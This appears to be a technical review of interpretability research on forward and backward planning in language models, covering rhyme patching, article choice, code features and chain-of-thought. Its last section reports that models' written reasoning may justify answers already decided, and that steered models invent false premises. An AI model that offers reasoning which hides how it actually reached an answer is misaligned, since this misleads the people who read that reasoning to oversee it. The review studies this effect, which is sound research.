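Ma and Rui measured how much more accurate a probe at the line break was than one at the first token of the second line. If models carried all earlier information forward, the two probes should do about equally well. In Gemma 3, the gap grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. It was also clearly above zero in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but not in Qwen3 or Llama models up to 8B. Ma and Rui took the largest gap across all layers, which inflates the figures somewhat and matters most for small gaps like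 the one in Gemma 3 1B. Even so, the evidence is fairly strong that larger models hold more rhyme information at the line break than just after it.

They then patched activations between five pairs of first lines, which end in "fright" and "fear", "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", and "grief" and "pain". The prompts they list also supply the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". These words are the same whichever rhyme the line ends with, so a different opening can't be what leads the model to the new rhyme.

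In one version of the experiment, they replaced the activations at a position in every layer at once. The table gives the target rate for each model, in 100 runs per position:

| Model | Rhyme word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
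| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The rates in the middle column are useful mainly as a ceiling for the line-break rates. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the rhyme word, so replacing everything the model computes at that word is practically the same as replacing the word in the prompt. The middle column's rates are therefore close to each model's ordinary success rate at rhyming with the donor's word. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the line break achieved 67% against a ceiling of about 85%, even though the original rhyme word was still in the prompt.

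In the other 13 models combined, patching the line break produced the target rhyme in 31 of 1,300 runs (2.4%). Some of these rhymes may be accidental. Qwen3 0.6B, for example, produced the target rhyme in 7% of runs when Ma and Rui patched the line break, but in only 1% when they patched the rhyme word. Patching any token after the line break produced no target rhymes.

At least six of the 14 models had a probe gap clearly above zero, but the rhyme followed a change at the line break in only one of them. Gemma 3 12B, for example, rhymes at least as reliably as the 27B model on these prompts, and a probe at its line break outperforms one at the next token. But patching the line break in all layers never changed its rhyme to the donor's.

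These negative results come from only five pairs of prompts, but other tests gave similar results. Maar and colleagues used 20 pairs of rhyme groups and also found no pronounced effect at the line break in the Qwen3 models, the Llama models or the smaller Gemma 3 models. Ma and Rui checked their three largest models by steering between ten rhyme groups and again found an effect at the line break only in Gemma 3 27B. In a much larger patching test on Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin obtained the donor's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching.

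### The shift around layer 30

Ma and Rui patched Gemma 3 27B one layer at a time and found the layers where the rhyme information moved from the rhyme word to the line break. Patching the rhyme word worked well in the early layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62. Over the same layers, the effect of patching the line break rose, peaking at 0.63 at layer 33. They call this change a handoff.

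Attention heads near layer 30 probably copy the rhyme from "fright" to the line break. After that, changing "fright" no longer affects the line break, and changing the line break starts to matter instead.

Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B showed no such shift. Patching the rhyme word redirected the rhyme in every layer, while patching the line break had almost no effect in any layer. These models evidently still read the rhyme from "fright" in their late layers when they write the second line.

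In the steering check on Gemma 3 27B, the effect at the rhyme word also fell near layer 30, while the target rate at the line break reached 0.85 to 0.95 between layers 30 and 40. A higher rate than the 0.63 from patching is expected because the steering vector was 1.5 times as long as the average difference between the two rhyme groups, so the patching rate is a better guide to how strongly ordinary rhyme information at the line break can influence the output. But the steering results come from many more prompts, so they are better evidence that the shift is not specific to five pairs of lines.

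Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the line break alone, so the line break is not the only position it can use. Together with the patching results, this suggests that the model usually follows the line break when the two positions indicate different rhymes, and that the rhyme word is enough when attention to the line break is blocked.

### Five attention heads

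Ma and Rui next looked for the heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma 3 27B. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by their attention weight from the line break to the rhyme word. The top three had weights of about 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, and a second group had weights between 0.35 and 0.55. The top five heads are all in layers 28 and 30, just before the line break takes over from the rhyme word.

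Replacing the output of any one head at the line break had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three together had almost none. Replacing the top five raised the target rate to 46%. In the path-patching version, which lets the new rhyme reach the line break only through the selected heads, the rate was 57%. That is 90% of the 63% that Ma and Rui achieved by replacing the entire activation at the best layer.

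The jump between three heads and five may mean that the new rhyme has to outweigh the original one, which the other heads and the rhyme word itself still supply. Ma and Rui report only how often the model wrote the new rhyme, not how probable it was, so their results would not show smaller contributions from single heads.

The 90% figure is imprecise because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts. The uncertainty interval for the recovered share extends beyond 100%. Ma and Rui also chose the number of heads that gave the highest rate. With five to nine heads, the rate varied from 44% to 57%, and with 15 it fell to 32%. Some of the additional heads may carry information that interferes with the rhyme, but variation between prompts could explain part of the decline.

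The evidence that a small group of heads is sufficient is stronger than the evidence for the exact percentage. Replacing randomly chosen heads never produced the target rhyme, and neither did replacing MLP outputs at the line break, however many Ma and Rui replaced. The rhyme information therefore seems to reach the line break through attention and to undergo little rhyme-specific computation there.

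### "Universal" and "only one model"

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Ma and Rui conclude that only Gemma 3 27B makes causal use of the rhyme information at the line break. Their measurements largely agree, although their conclusions sound incompatible. In both studies, changing the activation at the rhyme word redirects the rhyme in almost every model that can rhyme, while changing it at the line break affects Gemma 3 27B but not the Qwen3 or Llama models.

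Part of the apparent conflict arises because the studies tested different models. The other model that Maar and colleagues could steer at the line break was Gemma 2 9B, but Ma and Rui tested no Gemma 2 models, so "only one model" means one of their 14. Hanna and Ameisen changed about 40% of rhymes in the larger Qwen3 models by altering features at the end of the first line. The end of the line can include the rhyme word, so their result does not contradict the other two studies.

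The remaining disagreement is about what to call a change at the rhyme word. Maar and colleagues treat it as a change to the model's plan, whereas Ma and Rui say that a model that responds only there is "conditioning" on the rhyme word, that is, using its input.

Maar and colleagues make a good case that their vectors do more than exchange one word for another, because the vectors average over many different rhyme words. The researchers also considered whether a vector might merely insert a common word ending. Most rhyme words in the Gemma models are single tokens, and words that the tokenizer splits often have different last tokens. The results barely changed when the researchers considered only lines whose rhyme word was a single token in every model, so the vector must represent something more abstract than spelling.

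A model can predict the comma or line break after "fright" without knowing that the word rhymes with "night". If it works out the sound at "fright" and uses it seven or eight tokens later, it has done something useful in advance. The ordinary meaning of "plan" doesn't require the model to move the result to another token first. Steering at the rhyme word also changes the words in the middle of the line, which simply swapping the endings would not do.

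But a model that improvises would also change its ending if someone altered the sound stored at "fright". A word's sound is also a property of the input, however abstractly the model represents it. The model may compute it every time the word appears, even when no rhyme is due.

In Ma and Rui's test at the line break, an improvising model would keep the original rhyme, as 13 of their 14 models did. A positive result at the line break therefore rules out improvisation, unlike a positive result at the rhyme word.

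A negative result at the line break is harder to interpret. The model may have stored a plan at the rhyme word, spread it across several positions so that no single patch can change it, or formed it only after writing part of the line. Ma and Rui's results show that most of the models do not depend on a rhyme stored at the line break alone, but they do not rule out planning.

Ma and Rui's definition of a causally active planning site is also broader than their headline suggests. The rhyme word meets it in most of their models. They could have described their finding as a difference in where models keep the plan, as they do in parts of the paper.

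Nearly all of these models use the information that a probe reads at the rhyme word, but the probe may detect little more than the sound of a word already in the text. At the line break, a probe reads information that Gemma 3 27B can use, whereas most of the other models apparently do not use it. Researchers who report decoding a planned rhyme should therefore say at which position they read it.

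### Why these models and not others

Size alone does not explain which models use the line break. Steering at that position affects Gemma 2 9B but has no comparable effect on the larger Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Within Gemma 3, the effect appears between 12 and 27 billion parameters, but one positive model is not enough to establish a general threshold.

Differences in tokenization do not seem to explain why steering at the line break works in some models and not others. In Ma and Rui's prompts, the first line ends in a comma followed by a line break. Qwen3 and Llama 3 treat the two as a single token, whereas Gemma 3 gives the line break its own token. But the smaller Gemma 3 models tokenize the text the same way and still show no effect. Steering at the line break was also ineffective in Qwen3 and Llama 3 in the experiments by Maar and colleagues, and the example lines they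 print have no comma at the end.

A model can rhyme well without using the line break, as Gemma 3 12B does. Maar and colleagues leave open whether using it helps models in some other way. Both open models that clearly use it come from Google, so something in Google's design or training may have contributed, but neither study identifies what.

### A rhyme sound or a particular word

Even a positive result at the line break doesn't show what information is stored there. In Gemma 3 27B, five heads appear to copy something from "fright" to the line break, two tokens later. If they copy only the word's sound, the line break repeats a fact about the input. The model uses that fact, but it may not choose the word "night" until much later. All of the patching experiments and most of the steering experiments on open models count any word with the right rhyme as a success, so they can't distinguish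 a stored sound from a stored word.

Maar and colleagues tried to steer the two models that respond at the line break to end a line in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse. Because the two words rhyme, a vector that carried only the sound could not favor one over the other. The researchers had Claude write first lines that strongly suggested one of the words and kept those that led to that word at least 80% of the time, which left only a handful for each. They then steered at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight" and sampled 500 second lines.

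The probability of either word changed by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, less than when Maar and colleagues steered between rhyme groups. They say that similar experiments gave similar results, and suggest that the ability to plan a specific word may develop in larger models. Each vector came from a handful of lines, which may also have made it less accurate, so the weak effect does not show that these models never choose the word early. The larger effect in Gemma 3 27B suggests that its activations at the line break carry some information beyond the sound, though the topic of the suggestive lines could also have influenced the ending.

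The clearest evidence for a stored word comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model shifted towards "habit". Both words rhyme with "grab it", so a change in the rhyme sound alone cannot explain the shift. In the open models, no one has yet removed one candidate word at the line break and checked whether the model switches to another word with the same rhyme.

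## Whether the planned word shapes the words before it

A change of rhyme is evidence only of forward planning, because the model could use the stored rhyme just to choose the last word. Tests of backward planning check whether the stored rhyme also affects the words leading up to the last one.

In the best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the carrot couplet with "His hunger was a powerful habit" when its "rabbit" features were suppressed. As Maar and colleagues note, the comparison in the original line ("like a starving rabbit") is gone too, so the change begins before the last word.

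A change in the words between the line break and the rhyme is not enough to show that a planned word shaped them. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin injected a word at the line break in Gemma 2 2B while suppressing the original rhyme. The injected word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none in unaltered runs, but the intervention never redirected the rhyme. An experimenter who checked only whether the line had changed would have counted nearly all the samples as successes.

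Researchers can easily check whether the new words suit the new ending when a later word grammatically determines an earlier one. This is harder in poetry, because many different lines can lead to the same rhyme.

### "A" or "an" before a planned noun

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and recorded whether the models continued with "a" or "an". The 458 descriptions covered professions and concrete objects, and 105 of them required "an".

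All five models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, did well when "a" was correct, but the two smallest wrote "a" every time. Accuracy on "an" rose with size, and only the 14B model got more than 80% of these cases right. However, when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, the smaller models generally produced the intended noun more than 60% of the time.

To find features that might represent the planned noun, they looked at the last word of the prompt, "is". They selected features that raised the score of the noun, or that had the noun in at least 5 of the 10 texts where they were most active. They then ran two interventions:

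- Where the model had chosen the right article, they set these features to zero.
- Where it had chosen the wrong one, they multiplied the features by five.

Zeroing the features made "an" less probable where it was correct, and multiplying them made it much more probable. The same happened in the 4B and 8B models. Neither intervention had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the more common article and the models write it by default. A model can write "a" without any information about "therapist", so the evidence for backward planning comes from the "an" cases, which are less than a quarter of the total.

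As a control, Hanna and Ameisen altered the same number of randomly chosen features active at the same position. Zeroing these features occasionally lowered accuracy, but multiplying them did not raise it, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain the improvement.

The number of active noun features also helps explain the errors of the 4B and 8B models. When these models wrongly wrote "a", far fewer noun features were active than when they correctly wrote "an". In the 14B model, many noun features were active in both cases.

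### Direct effects and stored phrases

The "accountant" features might raise the score of "an" directly, without any computation that works back from the noun to its article. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all other features at their original values. Zeroing the noun features then did less harm, and multiplying them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the effect therefore seems to pass through later features, including some that promote "a" or "an".

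They also used the noun features to steer ordinary story text. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, which is further evidence that these features do not simply promote articles. This result may also mean that the noun affects the article mainly where the sentence already calls for one.

Another possibility is that the model stores "an accountant" as a single phrase, so writing "an" begins that phrase rather than preparing for a later word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models show the same behaviour with "there is 1 dog left", and that a model is much less likely to treat "is 1 dog" as a unit. This weakens the objection as a general explanation, but the model could still store "an accountant" as a phrase.

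Their data suggest that the noun is not tied so closely to its article. When they supplied the wrong article, the best models still produced the intended noun in 30% to 40% of cases. Even a model that stores whole phrases must select the right phrase before it writes the article. The objection therefore matters more for how far ahead the model plans, which is only one word in these examples, than for whether the noun influences the article.

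### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

The test with "is" and "are" used 360 prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The model has to work out the number before it can choose the verb. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always wrote "is" when the answer was 1. The two smallest models could do the subtraction, but they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

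Zeroing or multiplying the features for the number changed the verb only where "is" was correct, and those cases also had the most such features to alter. Holding the other features fixed again weakened the effect, but less than it did for "a" and "an".

The Spanish test found little evidence that the planned noun affects the article before it. Spanish articles depend on the noun's grammatical gender, so a model describing a sea animal with eight tentacles should write "el" before "pulpo" (octopus). No model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and altering the noun features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this mainly to a shortage of such features. Those they did find were active on the English noun, which has no gender. The transcoder may have missed others, so the small effect of the intervention is weak evidence on its own. Together with the models' poor accuracy,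 however, it suggests that the noun influences the article only weakly, if at all.

Hanna and Ameisen also tried ten Chinese sentences. Chinese places a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and the choice depends on the noun. They suppressed the noun features from one sentence and injected those from another. The models wrote the measure word that matched the injected noun in 20% to 52% of cases, and larger models generally did so more often.

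A swap like this is a more demanding test than zeroing, because it has to produce one particular word. But about half of the effect remained when the researchers allowed only direct effects. They suggest that some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so the noun features can promote them directly. The Chinese result is therefore weaker evidence of a separate backward step than the result for "an".

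### Steering an answer towards another noun

Maar and colleagues steered answers to questions to test whether a planned noun affects the choice of "a" or "an" before it. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale" or "eye" and "heart", and wrote 13 questions for each noun that suggested it as the answer. To steer from one noun to the other, they took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of questions and added it near the end of a new question.

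In all 23 models, steering changed the article in the expected direction. For example, steering from "elephant" towards "whale" made "an" less common and "a" more common. The models used the target noun less often after steering than when they answered questions meant to elicit it. Steering worked better on neutral questions that suited both nouns, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

However, one set of questions leads to answers that begin with "an", and the other to answers that begin with "a", so the difference between their averages may contain information about the article itself. The vector could change the article directly, and the model could then pick a noun to fit it, which is the reverse of backward planning.

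A small experiment with "is" and "are" in Gemma 3 27B addresses this. Maar and colleagues used questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and started the answer with "Now there". They steered at the question mark, using ten test questions for each answer:

| Correct answer | Steered towards | New verb | New number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | "is" in 9.4% of cases | "1" in 9.0% |
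| 1 | 3 | "are" in 52.8% | "3" in 0% |

For the question about the keys, steering produced "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. Because there were only ten questions, 93% on this one is enough to give an average of 9.3%, so it may account for almost all of the change from "are" to "is". In the other direction, steering often changed the verb but never produced the intended number, so the vector seems to have affected the verb without changing the planned answer.

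Maar and colleagues then added "is" to the prompt without steering, and the model never continued with "1". So the steered model did not write "1" merely because it had already written "is". This control has to be repeated for each model, because Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 14B and 32B do tend to write "1" after an incorrect "is". The control does not rule out that the steering vector changed the verb and the number separately. Maar and colleagues reasonably describe their result as suggestive.

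### Regenerating the last word of a line

A line of poetry has no single word that must agree with the rhyme. Maar and colleagues therefore measure whether the line as a whole leads to a word with the right sound:

1. Give the model a first line, such as "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", and let it write the second. Gemma 2 9B's most likely version was "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
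2. Delete the first line, so that nothing in the prompt calls for a rhyme.
3. Delete the last word of the second line, leaving "And stood for years, enduring every".
4. Let the unsteered model supply a new last word, and count how often it belongs to the original rhyme group.
5. Compare this rate with the average rate for the other rhyme groups, which shows how often a group appears by chance.
6. Repeat the test with lines that the model wrote while steered towards another rhyme, and count words from the new group.

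In all 23 models, unsteered lines led to the original rhyme more often than chance. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often, so steering had changed the words before the rhyme to fit the new ending.

An analysis of Gemma 2 9B shows how this can happen. After "And stood for years, enduring", the model is more likely to continue with "every trick" when unsteered, and with "sun and rain" when steered towards words like "rain". Maar and colleagues measured the logit of "sun" minus the logit of "every" at that point. The difference was −2.6 without steering and 5.5 with it. They then ran the model without steering, but replaced the outputs of the two attention heads that attend to the rhyme with their outputs under steering. This raised the difference to 4.6, so the two heads accounted for 89% of the steering effect. In three other couplets, they accounted for 59% to 93%.

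This is good evidence of backward planning over a short distance, since the model outputs "sun" partly because that word makes "rain" possible. But the four examples come from points where steering had an unusually large effect on the next word. And the two heads usually affect the prediction only near the end of the second line. A line can pass the regeneration test even if the rhyme influenced only its last few words.

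The topic could also raise the score. A first line that ends in "light" will often lead to a second line about stars or darkness, which may suggest "night" even if the model did not prepare for a rhyme. Steering reduces this problem because the first line keeps its original topic, but an average over lines that end in "night" and "light" may contain some of their topic. Comparing the results with prose on the same subjects would help separate topic from rhyme.

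### The opposite result in Qwen3 couplets

Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines on 43 topics and reached a different conclusion. Qwen3 14B rhymed about 60% of the time without intervention. Steering the larger models at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases.

Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged from the original sooner than randomly sampled lines did. To test whether the new words suited the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and steered lines, then had the model complete each one while steering it towards the new rhyme.

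The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either version of the line, so the altered words had not made that rhyme noticeably easier to produce. When the researchers turned steering off, the model returned to the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time after the original line and about 60% of the time after the altered one. This gap may not mean that the altered line suited the original rhyme less well, because the researchers had selected couplets that the model had already rhymed correctly, which inflates the first figure. The second figure is close to the rate at which Qwen3 14B normally rhymes.

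The features in these models suggest that information about the rhyme reaches the second line late. About halfway through that line, features that signal its approaching end become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy information about its sound. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by multiplying the end-of-line signals by five near the start of the second line. All but the smallest model then rhymed more than two words early, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Reversing the signals cut the rhyming rate to below 20%.

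This fits Ma and Rui's finding that Qwen3 models keep relying on the first line's rhyme word while they write the second line. If a model gets the rhyme sound only halfway through the second line, the sound can't normally shape the first half, so changes to the first half under steering are more likely to be a side effect of the intervention.

### What could explain the disagreement

The difference between model families cannot be the whole explanation, because the models that passed the regeneration test included Qwen3. The two measures also differ in several ways:

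| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| First line during the final test | Deleted | Kept |
| Steering during the final test | Off | On, when counting the new rhyme |
| Comparison | Rates for other rhyme groups | The original second line |
| What the steering adds | Average difference between rhyme groups | Sparse features for sounds |

The regeneration test is probably more sensitive. It removes the first line and turns steering off, so only the remaining words can favour a rhyme, and even a weak preference can show. In the Qwen3 test, the first line still favours the old rhyme while the injected features promote the new one. These two influences may decide most cases, so the words in between would have little effect.

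The interventions may also have changed different things. A difference of averages contains whatever the lines in a rhyme group share, which could include words and phrases as well as a sound. Hanna and Ameisen injected features for individual vowels and consonants, and their method found only some of the relevant features. A sound alone gives the model less to build a phrase around than a word like "rain" does.

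The choice of rhymes could also matter. Maar and colleagues used ten rhyme groups with many common words, some of which appear in stock phrases such as "day and night". Hanna and Ameisen took each new rhyme from a random couplet, so some of their rhymes would have had fewer such phrases.

Both results are compatible with models that adjust only the last few words of a line to fit the rhyme. Applying the regeneration test to the altered Qwen3 lines would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

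### Features for a particular coming word

Hanna and Ameisen found some signs of short-range planning in couplets written by Qwen3. In a minority of the couplets, a feature for a particular word was active before the model reached that word. For example, a "night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night".

They also tested such features by using them to steer the openings of simple children's stories. One unsteered continuation read "She saw a cat and started to follow it". Steering with the "night" feature at a higher strength changed it to "She saw a cat in the night". A "dream" feature often led to phrases such as "recurring dream". In these cases, the model added the target word and also changed the words before it.

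Hanna and Ameisen counted an output as a full success if it contained the target word, was coherent up to that word and had adapted the preceding words to fit it. At best, 10% of outputs met all three conditions. Larger models more often produced the target word and adapted the preceding words, but their outputs were no more coherent than those of smaller models.

Even the 10% may overstate the amount of planning. In a coherent sentence that contains "night", the words before "night" must fit it, so selecting coherent outputs also selects for suitable contexts. Hanna and Ameisen reduced this problem by excluding outputs that were identical to the unsteered text up to the target word, but people still had to judge whether the remaining changes were real adaptations.

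### Code and poems in Gemma 2 2B

A method that works on any text could show how common backward planning is. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) look for features that promote a word appearing later in the output. Suppressing the feature early must also change the next token and at least one other token before the later word, and remove the later word from the output. If a feature promotes the later word but affects the output only immediately before that word, they call this improvisation.

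They first tried the carrot couplet on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met both conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, and suppressing them did not change the words leading up to it. The model seems to have picked its rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, whereas Haiku planned its rhyme in advance.

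This is only one couplet, and rhyming is difficult for a model of this size. Jacopin found that the base version of Gemma 2 2B never rhymed after a single first line, but rhymed 78% of the time when the prompt began with another couplet.

Nainani and colleagues then examined 60 short Python exercises that the model had solved correctly. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unclassified. A case was ambiguous if, for example, the later word already appeared in the prompt or suppression made the output nonsensical.

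In one planned case, the model had to sort pairs by their second value. It wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the `1` selects that value. A feature that promoted "1" was already active at the word "sorted". When the researchers suppressed this feature before the comma, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

This example shows that the comma depended on the feature, but not necessarily that the model wrote the comma to reach the "1". Closing the bracket ends the expression, so the "1" disappears whatever made the model close it. A feature that mainly made another argument more likely could have passed the same test if it also happened to promote "1". Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some of their features promote several unrelated words along with the later one.

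They also report no comparison with random features suppressed equally strongly, which would be useful because suppression at similar strengths sometimes reduced the output to repeated quotation marks or a stream of "the". Their count of 13 is therefore better evidence that some features have early effects than that the model planned in all 13 cases.

The base model, which had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 80 times, but the planned exercises may have been harder. Nainani and colleagues found that the base model also had features that met their conditions, though some promoted the wrong word.

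In one exercise, the base model had to write a formula for the tetrahedral numbers (1, 4, 10, 20 and so on). Before it began, features promoting "2", which is in the correct formula, and features promoting a minus sign were both active. The model wrote an incorrect formula with a minus sign, but when the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct one. Random damage would rarely produce a correct formula, so this is better evidence of planning than a case where suppression only makes a word disappear.

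## Answers decodable before written reasoning

A language model often writes several sentences of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering a question. Researchers have found that a probe can often predict the answer from the model's activations before the reasoning starts. If the model uses what the probe reads, the reasoning may only justify an answer the model has already chosen, and people who read it to learn why the model gave that answer would be misled.

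The most detailed test so far is in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026). They conclude that models often determine their answer before writing any reasoning.

### A probe at the last token before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues tested two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question:

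- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima
- whether an action is socially acceptable, such as "telling on people"
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as one in which the footballer Lionel Messi shoots a free throw
- whether a statement follows from clues about the order of three objects

Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The probe used the activation at the final colon. For each task, Cox and colleagues used 500 training questions to compute the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers. They scored each of 500 test questions by the cosine similarity between its activation and this difference vector. The order of the two answer options was random, so the probe could not succeed by predicting the letter A or B.

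They report the AUC, also called AUROC. An AUC of 0.69 means that in 69% of pairs, a question the model answered "yes" scores higher than one it answered "no".

| Model | Anachronisms | Social | Sports | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
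| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |
| Average accuracy gain from reasoning (points) | 1.2 | −0.2 | 9.4 | 9.7 |

Cox and colleagues suggest that the probes do worst on logical deduction because reasoning helps most there, so the models work out the answer as they write. The last row supports this only in part. Reasoning helps almost as much on the sports questions, where the average AUC is 0.91. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gains the most from reasoning (24 points) and also has the highest AUC.

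### What the early readout may detect

Even an AUC near 1 doesn't show that the model has settled on an answer. The models were usually right, so a probe that detects an anachronism in the question will also predict the model's answer most of the time. Cox and colleagues don't compare their probes with a text-only predictor, which might do well just from the word "iPhone" in a sentence about a wartime battle.

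They think the probes detect general concepts such as "implausible", which determine the answer in the context of a particular question, rather than a stored "my answer is yes". To see which words each direction promotes, they multiplied it by the matrix that turns activations into token scores. In several models, the top five words for anachronisms included "impossible", though many of the other top words made no sense.

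In a separate test, Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer immediately. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of the answers changed. They take this as evidence that the answer exists before the reasoning, but the model could instead have worked it out from the question when it had to answer.

Replacing the reasoning with a version containing a mistake changed 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms, depending on the model, even though the probes were almost perfect at predicting answers on that task. A model's final answer can therefore differ from the one that was decodable before the reasoning began.

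*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of unused information in Gemma 2 9B. On problems about nested brackets, a probe recovered the current nesting depth with 82% accuracy, but the model solved none of the problems.

### Steering while the model reasons

To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activation at every token the model generated, in the layer where the probe was most accurate. They started with questions the model had answered correctly and pushed towards the opposite answer. For comparison, they pushed along random directions of equal length, perpendicular to the probe's direction.

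Pushing activations along the probe's direction flipped more answers than pushing them along random directions in every model and task. Cox and colleagues plot the flip rates without listing them, but *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) summarises the result as flips in over half of cases. Strong random pushes flipped about half of the answers, as guessing would. The advantage over random directions was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random pushes had less effect on these larger models.

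The comparison may understate the advantage over random pushes, because those were also tested on questions that the model had originally answered wrongly, and those answers are probably easier to flip. However, the flip rates exclude outputs with no readable answer, which became more common as the pushes got stronger.

The results were much weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, a model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering. The AUC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and on every task steering flipped hardly any more answers than random pushes did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write, but they acknowledge that their steering method may not suit such models.

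### Invented premises and unsupported conclusions

When steering led to a wrong answer, Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether the reasoning contained false premises and whether the conclusion followed from them. They had predicted two patterns. In *confabulation*, the model invents a premise that supports the new answer. For example, one model steered towards "yes" wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him shooting a free throw was plausible. In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were.

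Both patterns occurred, but most often an output had both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow. Cox and colleagues had 200 of the outputs judged twice to check for consistency. In the first round, the judge labeled 108 as having both faults, 47 as confabulations and 40 as non-entailments, and mistakenly called the other five sound. The two rounds gave the same label in 81.5% of cases.

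Cox and colleagues use these patterns to argue against two rival explanations. The first is that steering simply damages the model's ability to reason. They reply that random steering had less effect, and that a model must still be able to reason to invent a premise that fits a conclusion. This is convincing for the confabulations, but the 108 outputs with both faults look more like damage.

The second rival explanation is that steering changes the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Against this, Cox and colleagues point to non-entailment, where the answer changes even though the written premises still support the original one. But they also steered the answer tokens, which they acknowledge may have directly raised the score of the opposite answer. The confabulations are what we would expect if the altered reasoning had changed the answer. Neither pattern requires the model to use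 an answer it stored before the reasoning.

### Where the probe reads and where the steering acts

The main difficulty is that the probe and the steering apply to different positions:

```
question ... step by step:   | reasoning ...     | the best answer is: (A)
                         ^     ^^^^^^^^^^^^^       ^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^
                probe reads    steering acts       steering acts
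```

Steering began only after the colon, so it did not change the activation that the probe reads. The probe would have made the same prediction with or without steering, even when steering flipped the answer. The experiment shows that adding the direction throughout the reasoning can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses the information stored at the colon.

Cox and colleagues take no position on whether steering edits a mechanism by which the model commits to its answer in advance. They suggest a follow-up experiment that stops steering before the answer phrase. This would rule out a direct effect of steering on the answer tokens, but it would still change the activations during the reasoning and not those at the colon.

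A better test would patch only the colon:

1. Pair two similar questions that have opposite answers, such as one about Messi shooting a free throw and one about him taking a free kick.
2. Copy the activations at the colon, in all layers, from one run to the other.
3. Let the model reason and answer without further changes, and count how often it gives the donor's answer.
4. Repeat with a donor that has the same answer as the original question, to measure disruption.
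5. Repeat with the original reasoning already in place, so that the patch cannot work by changing the text.

If the donor's answer appeared often in step 3 and seldom in step 4, the activation at the colon could influence an answer several sentences later. If the answer stayed the same, the model might still have stored it at several positions, so changing one might not be enough. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) illustrates this problem with an experiment that used a trained prefix to change how three models judged syllogisms, then restored activations from runs without the prefix. Restoring only the position where the model gives its answer had almost no effect in two of the models. Restoring every prompt position reversed 74% to 82% of the change in all three.

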